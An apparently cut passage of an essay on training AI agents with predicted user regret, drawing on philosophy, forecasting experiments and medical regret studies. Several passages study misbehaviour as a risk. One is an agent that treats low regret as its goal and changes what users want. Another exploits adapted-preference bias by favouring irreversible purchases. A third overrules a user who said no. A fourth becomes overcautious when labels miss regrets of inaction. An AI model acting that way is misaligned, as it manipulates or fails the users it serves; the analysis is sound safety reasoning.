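| Regretful | Regretful | Sending Milo to school | Neither option |
| Glad, but perhaps only resigned | Glad | Breaking the boy's legs | Not acting |

When the predictions support neither option, one has to decide on other grounds. Howard advises against comparing how glad the person would be in each future, because the choice shapes the values that would make them glad. A regret predictor that scores every action will still rank the options, perhaps by a meaningless difference.

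Harman holds that predicted gladness counts in favour of a choice unless something defeats it, while Howard holds that it counts for nothing on its own and that the person deciding has to show what further fact it indicates. Howard's rule seems safer for an agent, which often won't know enough about the user's life to spot what would defeat the prediction. The comparison with parents also makes the agent's position look stronger than it is. Parents have authority over a baby, who can't be consulted, whereas an adult user can answer a question, and predicted gladness is a poor reason to overrule someone who has said no.

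### Learning from people who have already chosen

In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) sets out the philosopher L. A. Paul's argument that some choices can't be made rationally by imagining how they will turn out. People tell a woman who is deciding whether to have a child to think about what it would be like, but she can't know this beforehand, just as someone who has never seen colour can't know what it is like to see red. She therefore can't know the value of the experience for her, or compare it with the value of remaining childless. Such experiences can also change what a person most values, so she may judge the result by different priorities from those she had when she chose.

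Harman first replies that many people know a good deal about parenthood in advance. Harman had a much younger sister and a close friend with a baby, and found that loving a child felt much as expected. The second reply, which matters more here, is that you can have good reason to choose an experience without knowing what it is like. Suppose everyone who has opened a mysterious box reports an amazing new experience, is glad to have opened it, and seems to live a more fulfilling life. You can reasonably conclude that the box is worth opening. Similarly, a woman who can't imagine being a parent can rely on what parents and childless people tell her about their lives.

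Predicted regret is a kind of pooled testimony, since a model learns from what earlier users thought of choices the present user hasn't yet made. Harman's reply therefore supports the basic idea. Harman also identifies a source of error. Parents may say their lives are better for having had children when they really mean that they love their children. Harman suggests asking for their reasons. If a parent's main reason is that otherwise this child wouldn't exist, the listener should discount the verdict. If the parent has weighed what they gained, what they lost and what the alternative would have been like, the listener can rely on it. A yes-or-no regret label doesn't record these reasons. Harman thinks it is reasonable in general to rely on such testimony, but doesn't estimate how often people make this mistake.

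### Foreseeable regret as a flaw in a plan

A quite different line of thought holds that anyone who can already see that they will regret a plan should change it. Frank Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, takes this maxim from Edith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien" and states a version of it as *Desire Reflection*:

Des_now(X) = E_now[Des_later(X)].

A person should find X as desirable now as they expect, on average, to find it later. Someone who breaks this rule seems open to the same kind of exploitation as the traveller with circular preferences. They might pay 10 cents today to change their order for the day after tomorrow from orange juice to coffee, knowing that tomorrow they would pay 10 cents to change it back. They could refuse the first swap because they foresee the second, but Arntzenius still finds such foreseeable reversals troubling.

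The paper needs only a weaker rule, that *learning something* should not lead to a foreseeable reversal. If a friend began with your beliefs, shares your values, and has since learned more, but can only give advice, you should surely follow that advice. Your better-informed future self is in the same position as the friend. Harman's cases don't count against this rule, because the young mother's preference comes from loving her child and not just from new information.

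The rule allows choices that risk regret. If the user has a 15% chance of cancelling, the nonrefundable ticket is $23 better on average. Once the user's plans are settled, it may look better or worse than that, but the average across the possible outcomes is still $23. Buying it therefore satisfies the rule, even though some users will regret it. When the agent's choice doesn't affect the user's plans, maximising expected utility already satisfies Arntzenius's rule, so the rule adds no reason to minimise regret.

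Arntzenius uses the rule to choose between theories of rational decision. In the example, Mary can take box A alone or both box A and box B. Box B contains $1. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $10 in box A if they expected Mary to take only that box, and nothing if they expected her to take both. *Evidential decision theory* rates an act by the outcomes a person would expect on learning that they had chosen it. Under this theory, taking box A has an expected value of $9 and taking both has an expected value of $2, so Mary enters "A" into a computer. She is then shown the contents before the computer carries out her instruction. Whatever she sees, taking both boxes would be worth $1 more, and she knew beforehand that she would think so. Arntzenius concludes that the theory is unsatisfactory. *Desire Reflection*, a blog post, disputes this with a proof that a form of the rule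 follows from the matching principle for beliefs.

Under *causal decision theory*, which counts only what an act brings about, Mary should take both boxes from the start. But the theory has trouble with Johnny, who will regret whatever he decides. He can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to him if he isn't one and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He thinks there is only a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, so pressing is worth 8.9 on average. However, he also thinks that 90% of people who would press are psychopaths, so once he is sure that he will press, its value falls to −89. If he decides against pressing, he becomes sure that he isn't a psychopath and wishes he had decided to press.

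Arntzenius avoids this problem by having Johnny revise his beliefs until they stop changing, which leaves him roughly 10% confident that he will press the button. Arntzenius is not entirely happy with this solution, since it specifies what Johnny should believe about his action but not what he should do. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, James Joyce interprets the significance of potential regret differently. He argues that causal decision theory handles such cases correctly if the person considers all the available information before making a binding choice. The dispute is about unusual cases where deciding is itself evidence about the world, so it gives little guidance on ordinary decisions such as buying tickets.

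In more ordinary cases, a decision can be good even if you are certain to regret it. In *Why You'll Regret Not Reading This Paper*, Mark Schroeder (2018) recalls an example from Donald Regan. Ten miners are trapped in either shaft A or shaft B, and flood water is coming. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills them all, and if you block neither, one dies. If you have no idea which shaft they are in, you should block neither. Yet you know that when the miners come out, you will think you should have blocked the shaft they were in.

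If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, leaving both open is certain to look worse in hindsight than blocking the right one, while blocking shaft A has only a 50% chance of looking worse than another option. An agent that minimised the chance of regret would therefore block a shaft and lose five miners on average instead of one. The better-informed friend is no help, because you don't know which shaft the friend would name.

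One response is to judge regret by whether the decision was justified. Paddy McQueen (2017) defends a "Justified Decision Perspective" in *When should we regret?* and argues that it gives people reason to worry much less about future regret than many do. For regret labels, this would mean asking users both whether they now wish the agent had chosen differently and whether its choice was sensible given what it could have known.

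### Inferring values from expressed regret

Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Normative assumptions: regret*, gives regret a more basic role, as a way of finding out what people value. Armstrong describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward they are after and p is the planner, the more or less rational process that turns R into behaviour. Different pairs can produce identical behaviour. A perfectly rational person who wants something acts just like a perfectly anti-rational person who wants the opposite, so an observer can't tell from behaviour alone what someone wants. The observer has to add a *normative assumption*, which no observation can supply and which becomes part of the definition of what the person values. Armstrong suggests assuming that feelings and expressions of regret carry true information about reward.

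Suppose someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the phone. Their reward may have four parts:

- α, the value of getting the sword instead of the phone
- β, the value of saying "happy" instead of "unhappy", whatever the gift
- γ, the extra value of saying it after getting the sword
- δ, the extra value of saying it after getting the phone.

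If the person is fully rational, we can infer from their words that β + γ ≥ 0 and β + δ ≤ 0. If they are fully anti-rational, both inequalities reverse. We can't infer anything about α from the words in either case, because the person didn't choose the gift and might just like saying those words at those moments. The regret assumption adds α ≥ 0, which rules out everyone who really prefers the phone.

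The assumption doesn't rule out an anti-rational person who wants the sword, also wants to lie about it, and fails so badly at lying that they tell the truth. To exclude this person, Armstrong lets them influence which gift they receive. If they repeatedly try to get the sword and then say they are happy with it, the simplest explanation is that they are rational and want it. But people can be rational about getting things and irrational about describing their wishes, so this conclusion depends on a preference for simple explanations as well as on the regret assumption.

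That preference for simplicity is hard to satisfy because people don't always mean what they say. Someone who thanks a relative for a phone may still have wanted the sword. An accurate rule about when regret is sincere would be complicated, and a complicated rule makes it harder to tell values from biases and noise. Armstrong suggests asking people when such expressions are likely to be genuine. A reader of the post added that a person might regret every choice, in which case their regret would reveal nothing about their preferences. Armstrong soon asked in a follow-up post why other things people say shouldn't count too, and later described the original post as mainly superseded.

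### Regret as evidence and regret as a goal

Armstrong warns that the regret assumption needs to be balanced with others, or it will simply create a regret-minimiser. In the gift example, a system that treats the person's words as evidence uses them to estimate α, concludes that the person wants the sword, and tries to get it for them. If it instead treats the words as the goal, it needs only to hear "I'm happy with my gift", and could achieve that by changing what the person wants. The two systems behave alike as long as people say what they mean and their wishes don't change.

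If an agent's only reward is the negative of predicted regret, minimising predicted regret becomes the goal, even if the developer collected the regret labels as evidence of the user's interests. Training then favours any action with low predicted regret, regardless of why the prediction is low. To keep regret as evidence, the developer has to let other information override it. They could fit one estimate of the user's interests to regret labels, stated preferences and the reasons users give. They could also have the agent ask the user when predicted regret is high.

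Schroeder discusses a case where minimising regret and treating it as evidence lead to very different conclusions. People often say that parents seldom regret having a child, while childless people sometimes regret not having one. If so, minimising regret seems to require everyone to have as many children as possible, since the same reasoning applies to each further child. Treating regret as evidence does not lead to this conclusion, because parents' love for their children explains the pattern, which therefore gives little evidence about whether a particular person should become a parent.

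Regret also depends on attention. Schroeder imagines Crystal, a doctor ranking training programmes. She puts a famous hospital first, although she prefers two others, because if she went elsewhere and was unhappy, constant reminders of the hospital would make her regret worse. Schroeder finds her reasoning intelligible. But an agent that minimised regret for many users might favour well-known brands for the same reason, even if they were no better.

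Since regret is painful, it deserves some weight in its own right, but probably not much in most decisions. Schroeder gives the example of Aditya, who can choose between $1 million for certain and a 90% chance of $10 million. If the extra $9 million is worth as much to him as the first million, the gamble is worth 1.8 times as much as the certain million, before counting the 10% chance of regret. The regret would have to be more than eight times as bad as $1 million is good to make the certain million the better choice.

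Schroeder gives regret more weight in major life choices. In one example, Dwight has spent eight years building a small company and turns down a generous buyout because, if things went badly, he could deeply regret selling but not staying. Schroeder calls this *narrative regret*, a failure to come to terms with having been the author of one's own life, and thinks people can reasonably care a great deal about avoiding it. The account doesn't apply to minor purchases such as soap, so it doesn't support minimising regret over them. For a decision like Dwight's, it gives the agent a reason to offer a forecast and leave the choice to him, because he can't be the author of a decision that his agent made.

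## Experiments on how well people forecast regret

The simplest way for an agent to find out whether a user will regret a purchase is to ask before buying. If people forecast their own regret well, developers have little reason to train a model to do it for them. Psychologists have tested these forecasts mostly with small losses, such as missed trains and forgone prizes. Their results conflict, even between experiments that look almost the same.

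### Near misses and other losses

*Looking forward to looking backward* (Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues, 2004) tested the common belief that a near miss brings more regret than a clear loss. Students played a game modelled on the television show *The Price Is Right*. They arranged household products by price in two ways and chose one arrangement to play for a prize. Some students predicted how much regret they would feel if the arrangement they had rejected turned out to be correct (a near miss) or if both were wrong (a clear loss). Others experienced one of these losses and reported their regret. The forecasters expected more regret from a near miss, but students who had a near miss reported no more regret than those who clearly lost. Subway riders made the same mistake about narrowly missing a train.

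Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people who pay to avoid regret may be "buying emotional insurance that they do not actually need". On this view, a traveller who pays $80 extra for a refundable ticket is partly paying to avoid a feeling that would be milder than they expect. The ticket also gives them real protection against losing $300.

Two features of the contest may explain the result. The students were playing for a $40 T-shirt, but losers got a decal worth about $1 and reported their regret three minutes after hearing that they had lost, so they had a consolation and some time to dwell on it. *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined* (Fernandez-Duque and Landers, 2008) repeated the game with 92 students, a $10 prize and nothing for losers, and measured regret immediately by having each student mark a 225-millimetre line. This time people underestimated their regret. Students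 who had a near miss averaged 145.5, while those who only imagined one averaged 104.4. An extra group of forecasters, who played as real contestants, averaged 86.7.

The losers' behaviour fits their reports. All the students then played a card game in which nine cards paid $1 each and a tenth wiped out the player's winnings. After turning over as many cards as they had planned to, they could stop or risk one more. Of those who had just had a near miss, 78% stopped, compared with 33% of those who had imagined one.

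The reversal is less secure than it looks from these numbers, because 12 of the 30 students who had a real near miss suspected that the games were rigged or that they wouldn't get their money. (The cards did come up in a fixed order.) Fernandez-Duque and Landers excluded these twelve, whose regret averaged only 95, along with everyone else who had such doubts, which left 69 students in the whole experiment. Putting the twelve back would lower the average for a real near miss to about 125 and halve the gap. The exclusion is defensible, because someone who thinks a game is rigged has little reason to blame themselves for losing, but it removed 40% of the group that had the near miss and only about a sixth of the group that imagined the same loss.

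Neither team varied the consolation prize or the delay alone, so the two experiments can't show which mattered. Fernandez-Duque and Landers also cite earlier evidence that the direction of the error can depend on the kind of decision. People underestimate how much they will regret following bad advice and overestimate how much they will regret refusing good advice. If this also holds for advice from software, users may worry too little about accepting an agent's recommendation.

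Sevdalis and Harvey (2007), in *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, found a similar mixture. In their first experiment, people who had made reasonably high offers in a negotiation but unexpectedly failed to reach a deal felt less regret than they had predicted. A summary from the Association for Psychological Science, *Regrettably, Humans Mispredict Their Emotions After Decision Making*, plausibly attributes this to their having made sensible offers. In the second experiment, students predicted how they would feel about their mark on a piece of coursework. Those who did better than expected overestimated their rejoicing and slightly underestimated their regret, though the error about regret was only marginally significant. A student with an unexpectedly good mark has little to regret, so this result is a poor guide to how people forecast regret over bad outcomes.

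The results for everyday decisions look more like those from the subway than those from the card game. Bjälkebring, Västfjäll and colleagues (2016), in *Regulation of Experienced and Anticipated Regret in Daily Decision Making*, had 108 people keep an online diary for eight days. Participants forecast regret for 70% of their upcoming decisions but regretted 30% of the decisions they had already made. Some of those forecasts may have been useful warnings rather than mistakes, since people who foresee regret can act to prevent it.

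Part of the disagreement may come from treating regret as one thing. Researchers can measure the feeling (wanting to kick oneself, for example) separately from the judgement that another option would have been better, each on a scale from 1 to 7. In one experiment, 51 students imagined losing a game for a chance at a $25 gift card, then played the game, which was rigged so that they lost. They forecast more of the feeling than they later reported (3.31 against 2.98), but their forecast of the judgement was about right (5.13 against 5.04). In a second experiment, some students forecast their regret and others played and lost. Forecasters who first wrote about the feelings that losing would bring overestimated total regret by more than a standard deviation. Those who instead wrote about the thoughts it would bring, such as wishing they had chosen another option, showed no significant error.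 The groups had only about 25 people each, so the experiment could have missed a moderate error.

### Why people overestimate their feelings

*Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) describes a broader pattern, the *impact bias*, in which people often overestimate how strongly they will react to future events and how long the reaction will last.

One cause of these errors is *focalism*, in which a person imagining an event forgets that other things will also occupy their attention. College football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, largely because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. The error shrank when they first wrote down how much time they would spend in the following days on classes, meals and friends. A traveller who imagines losing $300 is in a similar position, because a month later they will also be thinking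 about whatever made them cancel.

The other cause is that people rationalise bad outcomes quickly and don't foresee that they will. *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) calls the habits behind this rationalising a "psychological immune system". In one example it gives, people who received an unflattering personality assessment were less upset if it came from a computer than from a clinician, presumably because a machine's opinion is easier to dismiss. People who only imagined receiving the assessment expected to be equally upset either way.

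People have thousands of chances to learn from such errors, but they tend to misremember their forecasts. Once they know how they feel, they recall having predicted something close to it, so they don't notice the error. They also remember the peak of a past emotion better than how long it lasted, which makes it harder to learn that feelings fade. A developer who wants to know whether a user foresaw their regret therefore has to record the forecast when the user makes it.

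### The dispute over the impact bias

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that part of the bias came from how researchers asked their questions. In a typical experiment, people imagine an event, such as losing an election, and predict how happy they will feel "in general" some days later. After the event, they report how happy they are in general, but the researcher doesn't mention the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people take the first question to be about the event because they have just imagined it, but may have other things in mind when they answer the second.

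Levine and colleagues tested this with 394 students who had a favourite in the 2008 presidential election. Three weeks before the election, the students predicted how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. Their predictions were the same whether the question was about their feelings in general or about the result. After the election, John McCain's supporters were much happier in general than they had predicted, by 1.44 standard deviations. But they were as unhappy about Obama's victory as they had predicted. Obama's supporters were slightly happier about it than they had predicted. In a separate survey about the next election, at least three quarters of the students who were asked about their feelings in general said they had understood the question to be about the result.

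An experiment on exam marks showed that better wording could reduce the error. The researchers asked some students first how they would feel about their mark and then how they would feel in general, which made it clear that these were different questions. Among students whose marks disappointed them, the average error fell from 1.94 to 0.63 points on a nine-point scale.

Levine and colleagues then pooled 84 earlier studies, which had 9,870 participants in total. The table gives the average overestimate in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

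| Later question | Asked immediately | Asked after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| How do you feel in general? | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| How do you feel about the event? | −0.01 | 0.37 |

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues had left out studies that contradicted their claim, misclassified and miscoded others, and averaged together conditions that earlier researchers had designed to produce opposite effects. Their corrections raised the figure for questions about the event from 0.37 to 0.53 when asked after a delay, and from −0.01 to 0.50 when asked immediately. They also objected that the analysis counted a two-minute gap as a delay, although people are surely still thinking about an event two minutes later.

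*Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2013) answers the last objection with an experiment. Forecasters read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article. Their predictions averaged 4.92 out of 9. Other people read the article. Those who rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, not significantly different from the forecast. Those who first answered a few questions about the writing averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93. After a short distraction, a fairly accurate forecast became a large overestimate. The three-minute wait in the T-shirt contest therefore looks more important, though sadness about a stranger's child may fade faster than regret over one's own choice.

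Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood. They disagree about how accurately people predict how strongly they will feel when they think about the event. Estimates of that error range from zero to half a standard deviation, and each disputed estimate rests on only seven studies. Levine and colleagues have the better argument about method, because they applied one coding scheme to every study, while Wilson and Gilbert recoded selected ones. But the explanation Levine and colleagues prefer doesn't cover all the research on regret. A person asked about regret is unlikely to think the question is about their general mood. And the subway riders, whom Levine and colleagues classified as answering immediately, still showed an error of 0.81 standard deviations. The corresponding figure for Fernandez-Duque and Landers is −0.36.

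More recent work hasn't settled how well people forecast regret. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (2024), a short review of studies from the preceding few years, describes the evidence on forecasting errors as mixed and identifies only one recent study that measured regret. Most researchers studied more agitated emotions, such as anger and excitement, or averaged several emotions together.

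A regret label should come from a question that names the agent's action, because a person's mood can recover while their feelings about an event remain strong. Levine and colleagues mention people who kept electronic diaries before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A few months after the attacks, their everyday emotions had returned to what they were before, but they reported intense fear, sadness and anger when asked about the attacks. A user whose agent deleted their family photographs may likewise be in a good mood a month later and still bitterly regret the deletion whenever something reminds them of it. A survey of general satisfaction would not measure that regret.

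### Reversibility, feedback and inaction

The answer to even a well-worded question can depend on more than the quality of the decision. Gilbert and Ebert found that people come to like a choice more when they can't reverse it. They taught students to shoot and print black-and-white photographs, then asked each student to give up one of their two best prints. Some could swap the prints within the next few days, while others had to make a final choice. Over those days, students who couldn't swap grew fonder of the print they had kept, relative to the one they gave up, than students who could. Only one student asked to swap. About a week later, after the chance to swap had expired, the difference remained but was only marginally significant. Other students predicted that being able to swap would make no difference to their feelings.

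People might choose more carefully when a choice is final, so Gilbert and Ebert ran a second experiment in which students learned only after choosing whether they could exchange their choice. Sixty students ranked nine art posters and then picked either their third or their fourth favourite to take home. Fifteen minutes later, those who couldn't exchange their poster ranked it about 0.7 of a place higher on average, while those who had a month to exchange it ranked it about where they had before. When Gilbert and Ebert described the two arrangements to another group, most preferred the one that allowed an exchange, even though it left people less satisfied.

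These experiments were small, with about 25 to 30 people reporting real experiences in each, and the key results only just reached statistical significance. The students were also choosing between two things they liked about equally. It is easier to grow fond of a poster than to accept the loss of a thesis, so the effect may be weak or absent when an agent does serious damage.

If the effect does extend to an agent's purchases, buyers of nonrefundable tickets would report somewhat less regret than their decision warrants, because they have had to make peace with it, while buyers of refundable tickets would go on wondering whether to cancel. A model trained on both sets of reports would learn to favour the irreversible purchase. Philosophers worry about preferences that adapt to shrinking options, and here that adaptation would be a measurable bias in the data that an agent could exploit.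 The experiments don't show that the option to undo is worthless, because an undo period protects the few people who made a real mistake while slightly reducing everyone else's satisfaction, and an average rating hides the difference between the two groups.

Regret also depends on what people find out. In experiments published in 1996, Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues offered people a choice between a safer and a riskier gamble that they found about equally attractive. Everyone would learn the result of the gamble they chose. Some would also learn the result of the safer gamble whatever they chose, and others the result of the riskier one. People tended to choose the gamble whose result they would see anyway, which protected them from regret because they would never find out how the other gamble had turned out. The wish to avoid regret made people either more cautious or more daring, depending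 on which result they would see.

Experienced regret in the price-guessing game also depended on feedback. In Fernandez-Duque and Landers's version, people reported much more regret when told that the arrangement they had rejected was correct than when told that both were wrong. Few of an agent's decisions come with such clear feedback. Someone who cancels a trip knows what a refundable ticket would have saved, but someone whose agent chose between two hotels never sees the other one. Regret rates for these two kinds of decision are therefore not comparable.

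The timing of the question matters too. In the 1990s, Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec found that people tend to regret things they did more in the short run, and things they failed to do more in the long run. In one of their scenarios, two students are unhappy at their universities, one after transferring and the other after deciding to stay. Most people thought the student who transferred would feel more regret at first, but the one who stayed would feel more in the end. When people look back over their lives, their largest regrets are also mostly about things they didn't do.

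Keinan and Kivetz (2008), in *Remedying Hyperopia*, describe evidence that choosing the responsible option over an indulgence seems right at the time but causes growing regret as the years pass. They suggest that people take a broader view of a choice once it is far in the past.

A developer who collects regret labels after a week or a month will therefore mostly record regret about actions, not inaction. A user may regret a clumsy job application within days of the agent sending it, but if the agent never applies because it judges the job a poor match, the user may regret that only years later, if they ever learn about the vacancy. A system that requests labels only after the agent acts will collect none for the unsent application. Training on such labels would make an agent too reluctant to act, which is tolerable when the alternative is deleting files but more serious when the agent's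 job is to find opportunities.

### Asking users or predicting their reports

The errors in these experiments are uneven, so users' forecasts could rank an agent's options incorrectly, which wouldn't happen if users exaggerated all their future regrets by the same factor. People exaggerated the difference between near misses and clear losses in one version of a game and understated it in another, and they didn't expect reversibility to matter. Sevdalis and Harvey advise people to discount the regret they anticipate, but a uniform discount wouldn't correct such errors, and it would make forecasts less accurate for users who already underestimate how much they will regret following bad advice.

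Suppose a traveller has a 25% chance of cancelling. They forecast a regret of 8 out of 10 if they cancel and lose $300 on a nonrefundable ticket, and 2 out of 10 if they fly after paying $80 extra for a refundable one. Their expected regret is 2.0 for the nonrefundable ticket and 1.5 for the refundable one, so the agent should buy the refundable ticket. If both regrets turn out half as strong as forecast, the averages are 1.0 and 0.75, and the choice stays the same. But if the traveller rationalises the $300 loss down to 4 and still rates their regret about the $80 at 2, the averages are 1.0 and 1.5. An agent relying on accurate predictions of these later ratings would buy the nonrefundable ticket.

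In this example the mistaken forecast leads to the better purchase, because with a 25% chance of cancelling, the refundable ticket costs $285 on average and the nonrefundable one $300. A traveller who cancels a nonrefundable ticket has still lost $300 after the regret fades. A model that predicts how bad users will feel can therefore forecast regret more accurately than they do and still give the agent worse guidance.

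This is a reason to collect and predict users' judgements of a decision rather than their feelings about it. The answer to "Would the other ticket have been better for you?" should fade less than the urge to kick oneself. In the gift-card game, people also forecast this judgement more accurately than the feeling, so a model has less of an advantage over the user, at least where the user understands the options.

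Forecasts can also be accurate on average but poor for individuals, which matters because an agent acts for one person at a time. In the exam experiment, the students as a group predicted their feelings about their marks almost perfectly, but the correlation between each student's forecast and later report was only 0.31. Levine and colleagues attribute this low correlation partly to the wording of the question, since a mark "lower than you expect" could mean a slightly lower mark or a failed exam. The election experiment produced a correlation of 0.89, but that figure pools both candidates' supporters, so much of it may come from people knowing which candidate they supported. Levine and colleagues also cite an average correlation of 0.28 across 16 studies of various emotions. At a correlation of 0.28, forecasts account for about 8% of the variation in later reports.

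That leaves a model plenty of room to do better, especially if it is trained on the outcomes of thousands of similar bookings. It can learn that cancelled trips lead to less regret than travellers expect, or that people who follow an agent's advice regret it more, without knowing why. But none of these researchers compared people's forecasts with a model's. The user also has information the model lacks, such as whether a parent is ill or how badly they need the $300. An agent would probably do best to ask about those facts and give them to the model along with the user's own forecast. Follow-up studies of real medical choices are a better test of whether forecasts fail when the stakes are high.

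Asking users to forecast their regret may change the label they later give. In the gift-card game, students who had forecast their regret later reported an average of 4.01 on the seven-point scale, compared with 3.52 in a separate group who had made no forecast. The difference is just small enough that it could be chance, but it could also arise because people like to be consistent with what they have already said. A developer who wants to compare the two methods could ask a random half of users for a forecast before the agent acts, and ask all of them for a judgement a month later.

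## Follow-up studies of irreversible medical and life choices

Doctors have spent decades asking patients whether they regret medical treatments, some of which are as hard to undo as anything an agent might do. This has produced thousands of regret labels, some given more than ten years after the choice. But nearly all come from people who went ahead with a treatment, which limits their use in deciding whether to have one.

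### The Decision Regret Scale

Follow-up studies usually measure regret with the Decision Regret Scale. Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues (2003), in *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale*, gave it to four groups of patients who had faced different decisions. It has five statements, roughly that the decision was right, that the patient regrets it, that they would choose the same again, that it did them a lot of harm, and that it was wise. Patients rate each one from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* explains that researchers subtract 1 from each answer, multiply by 25, reverse the results for the regret and harm statements, and average all five to get a score from 0 (no regret) to 100. The scoring note in PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions*, a free protocol for researchers,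 leaves out the reversal and the averaging, so following it literally would give a score of 200 to a patient with no regret and 300 to a patient with the most regret possible.

Brehaut and colleagues compared the scores with patients' other reports. Patients with more regret were less satisfied with the decision (correlations of −0.40 to −0.60), had more conflict over what to choose (0.31 to 0.52), and rated their quality of life slightly lower (about −0.25). Patients who had changed their decision scored much higher than those who hadn't. Regret on this scale is therefore related to satisfaction but distinct from it. However, these checks mostly compare a patient's opinions with each other, and none tests whether the other option would have been better.

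The original researchers also didn't test whether people give the same answers twice. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale* and found a reliability of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so a single score is a fairly noisy label. Scores can be much noisier, as they were among the lung cancer patients in *Decision‐Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy*. Their five answers barely correlated, with an internal consistency of 0.40, compared with at least 0.81 in the original groups.

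Regret scores are usually low, with a mean of 16.5 across 44 studies of real health decisions, but their distributions can be lopsided. In *Decision regret after external beam radiotherapy and high dose-rate brachytherapy boost*, 108 men treated for prostate cancer at least two years earlier had a mean score of 11, but 49% scored zero and 12% scored above 25. Canadians in *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* averaged 28.8, perhaps partly because the researchers had asked about their most difficult decision.

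Many researchers turn the score into a yes-or-no label, counting either scores of 25 and over or only scores above 25 as high regret. The difference matters because a patient who marks "agree" for each favourable statement and "disagree" for each unfavourable one scores exactly 25. Under the first rule, that patient is classified as having high regret despite denying any regret about the choice. *Function drives 1‐year decision regret in radical prostatectomy*, on the surgical removal of the prostate, sets the threshold at 10, which a patient can reach by giving the lowest-regret answer to three statements and the next-lowest to the other two.

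The most frequently reported predictors of regret are conflict over the decision, low satisfaction with it, poor physical health afterwards and anxiety. Szproch and Maguire reviewed 72 studies of cancer treatment and also found that regret was associated with an unsatisfactory decision process. In *Prevalence and determinants of decision regret in long-term prostate cancer survivors*, men who had shared in the decision had about 40% lower odds of regret, and men who screened positive for depression had 2.3 times the odds. The first result may be a reason for an agent to consult its user, though contented patients may also remember having had more of a say. The second suggests that a regret label partly reflects the state of the person who gives it, so a depressed user might give low ratings to all of an agent's bookings, whether good or bad.

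### Fourteen years after sterilisation

The US Collaborative Review of Sterilization followed 11,232 women aged 18 to 44 who had their fallopian tubes closed between 1978 and 1987. *Poststerilization regret* (Hillis et al., 1999) estimated how likely the women were to express regret in a follow-up interview within 14 years of the procedure.

| Group at the time of the operation | Expressed regret within 14 years |
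|---|---|
| Over 30 | 5.9% |
| 30 or younger | 20.3% |
| 30 or younger, youngest child born within the past year | 22.3% |
| 30 or younger, youngest child born 2–3 years before | 16.2% |
| 30 or younger, youngest child born 4–7 years before | 11.3% |
| 30 or younger, youngest child born 8 or more years before | 8.3% |
| 30 or younger, no previous births | 6.3% |

The younger women's rate was more than three times the older women's, and the risk was still 1.9 times as high after Hillis and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the groups. But age is only a rough guide to regret, because young women without children had a rate of 6.3%, about the same as women over 30. A cautious doctor might have been most reluctant to sterilise these women. They may have been unusually sure of their decision, especially if doctors turned away those who wavered. If so, the 6.3% wouldn't apply to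 every young childless woman who asks to be sterilised.

These rates are cumulative, so they can only rise with time, and they don't show how many women felt regret in the fourteenth year. The Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation, reports that 7% of 3,672 women of all ages in the same project expressed regret within five years. The combined 14-year rate is higher than 7% unless fewer than about one woman in thirteen was 30 or younger, so new regrets were probably still appearing after the fifth year. A developer who asks about an agent's action only once, after a month, might never hear about regrets of this kind. For other decisions, regret may level off sooner. *Association of Patient Comorbidities With Treatment Regret* cites rates of 13% five years after prostate cancer treatment and 14.6% fifteen years after diagnosis, although these come from different groups of men.

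The rate also depends on what counts as regret. According to *New data address impact of sterilization*, only about 2% of the sterilised women asked for a reversal, less than a third of the number who expressed regret. *Age and Risk of Sterilization Regret* points out that attempts to restore fertility are costly, risky and not always successful, so a woman can regret the operation and still see no point in asking. A developer who used requests to undo an action as regret labels would miss regret in the same way, especially for the actions that are hardest to undo. The wording of a direct question also matters. In a 2024 study of hysterectomy (removal of the womb) by King and colleagues, as summarised by the physician Morell, 32.5% of the younger group, aged up to about 30, regretted the surgery, but 39.0% regretted the loss of fertility. Some patients evidently regretted losing their fertility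 without thinking the operation was a mistake.

### Models that predict patients' regret

A few researchers have trained models to predict regret over medical decisions, which is roughly what a regret predictor would do for an agent's users. *Predicting 6-month decisional regret among family surrogate decision-makers of ICU patients* (Gong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) studied 336 people who had made treatment decisions for a relative in intensive care at one hospital in Hangzhou, China. The relatives answered questionnaires within three days of the patient leaving intensive care. Six months after the patient left hospital, they completed the Decision Regret Scale, and 49% scored 25 or more.

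The final model used five inputs: trust in physicians, skill at finding and judging health information online, household income, anxiety and depression. Gong and colleagues fitted it to 70% of the relatives and tested it on the rest. A simple logistic regression did best on the test group, with an AUC of 0.875. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen relative with high regret than to one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. XGBoost, a more flexible method, scored 0.999 on the relatives it was fitted to and 0.722 on the others, so it had largely memorised its data. The regression's test result looks partly due to luck, since it scored only 0.780 on the data used to fit it, and models normally do worse on new people.

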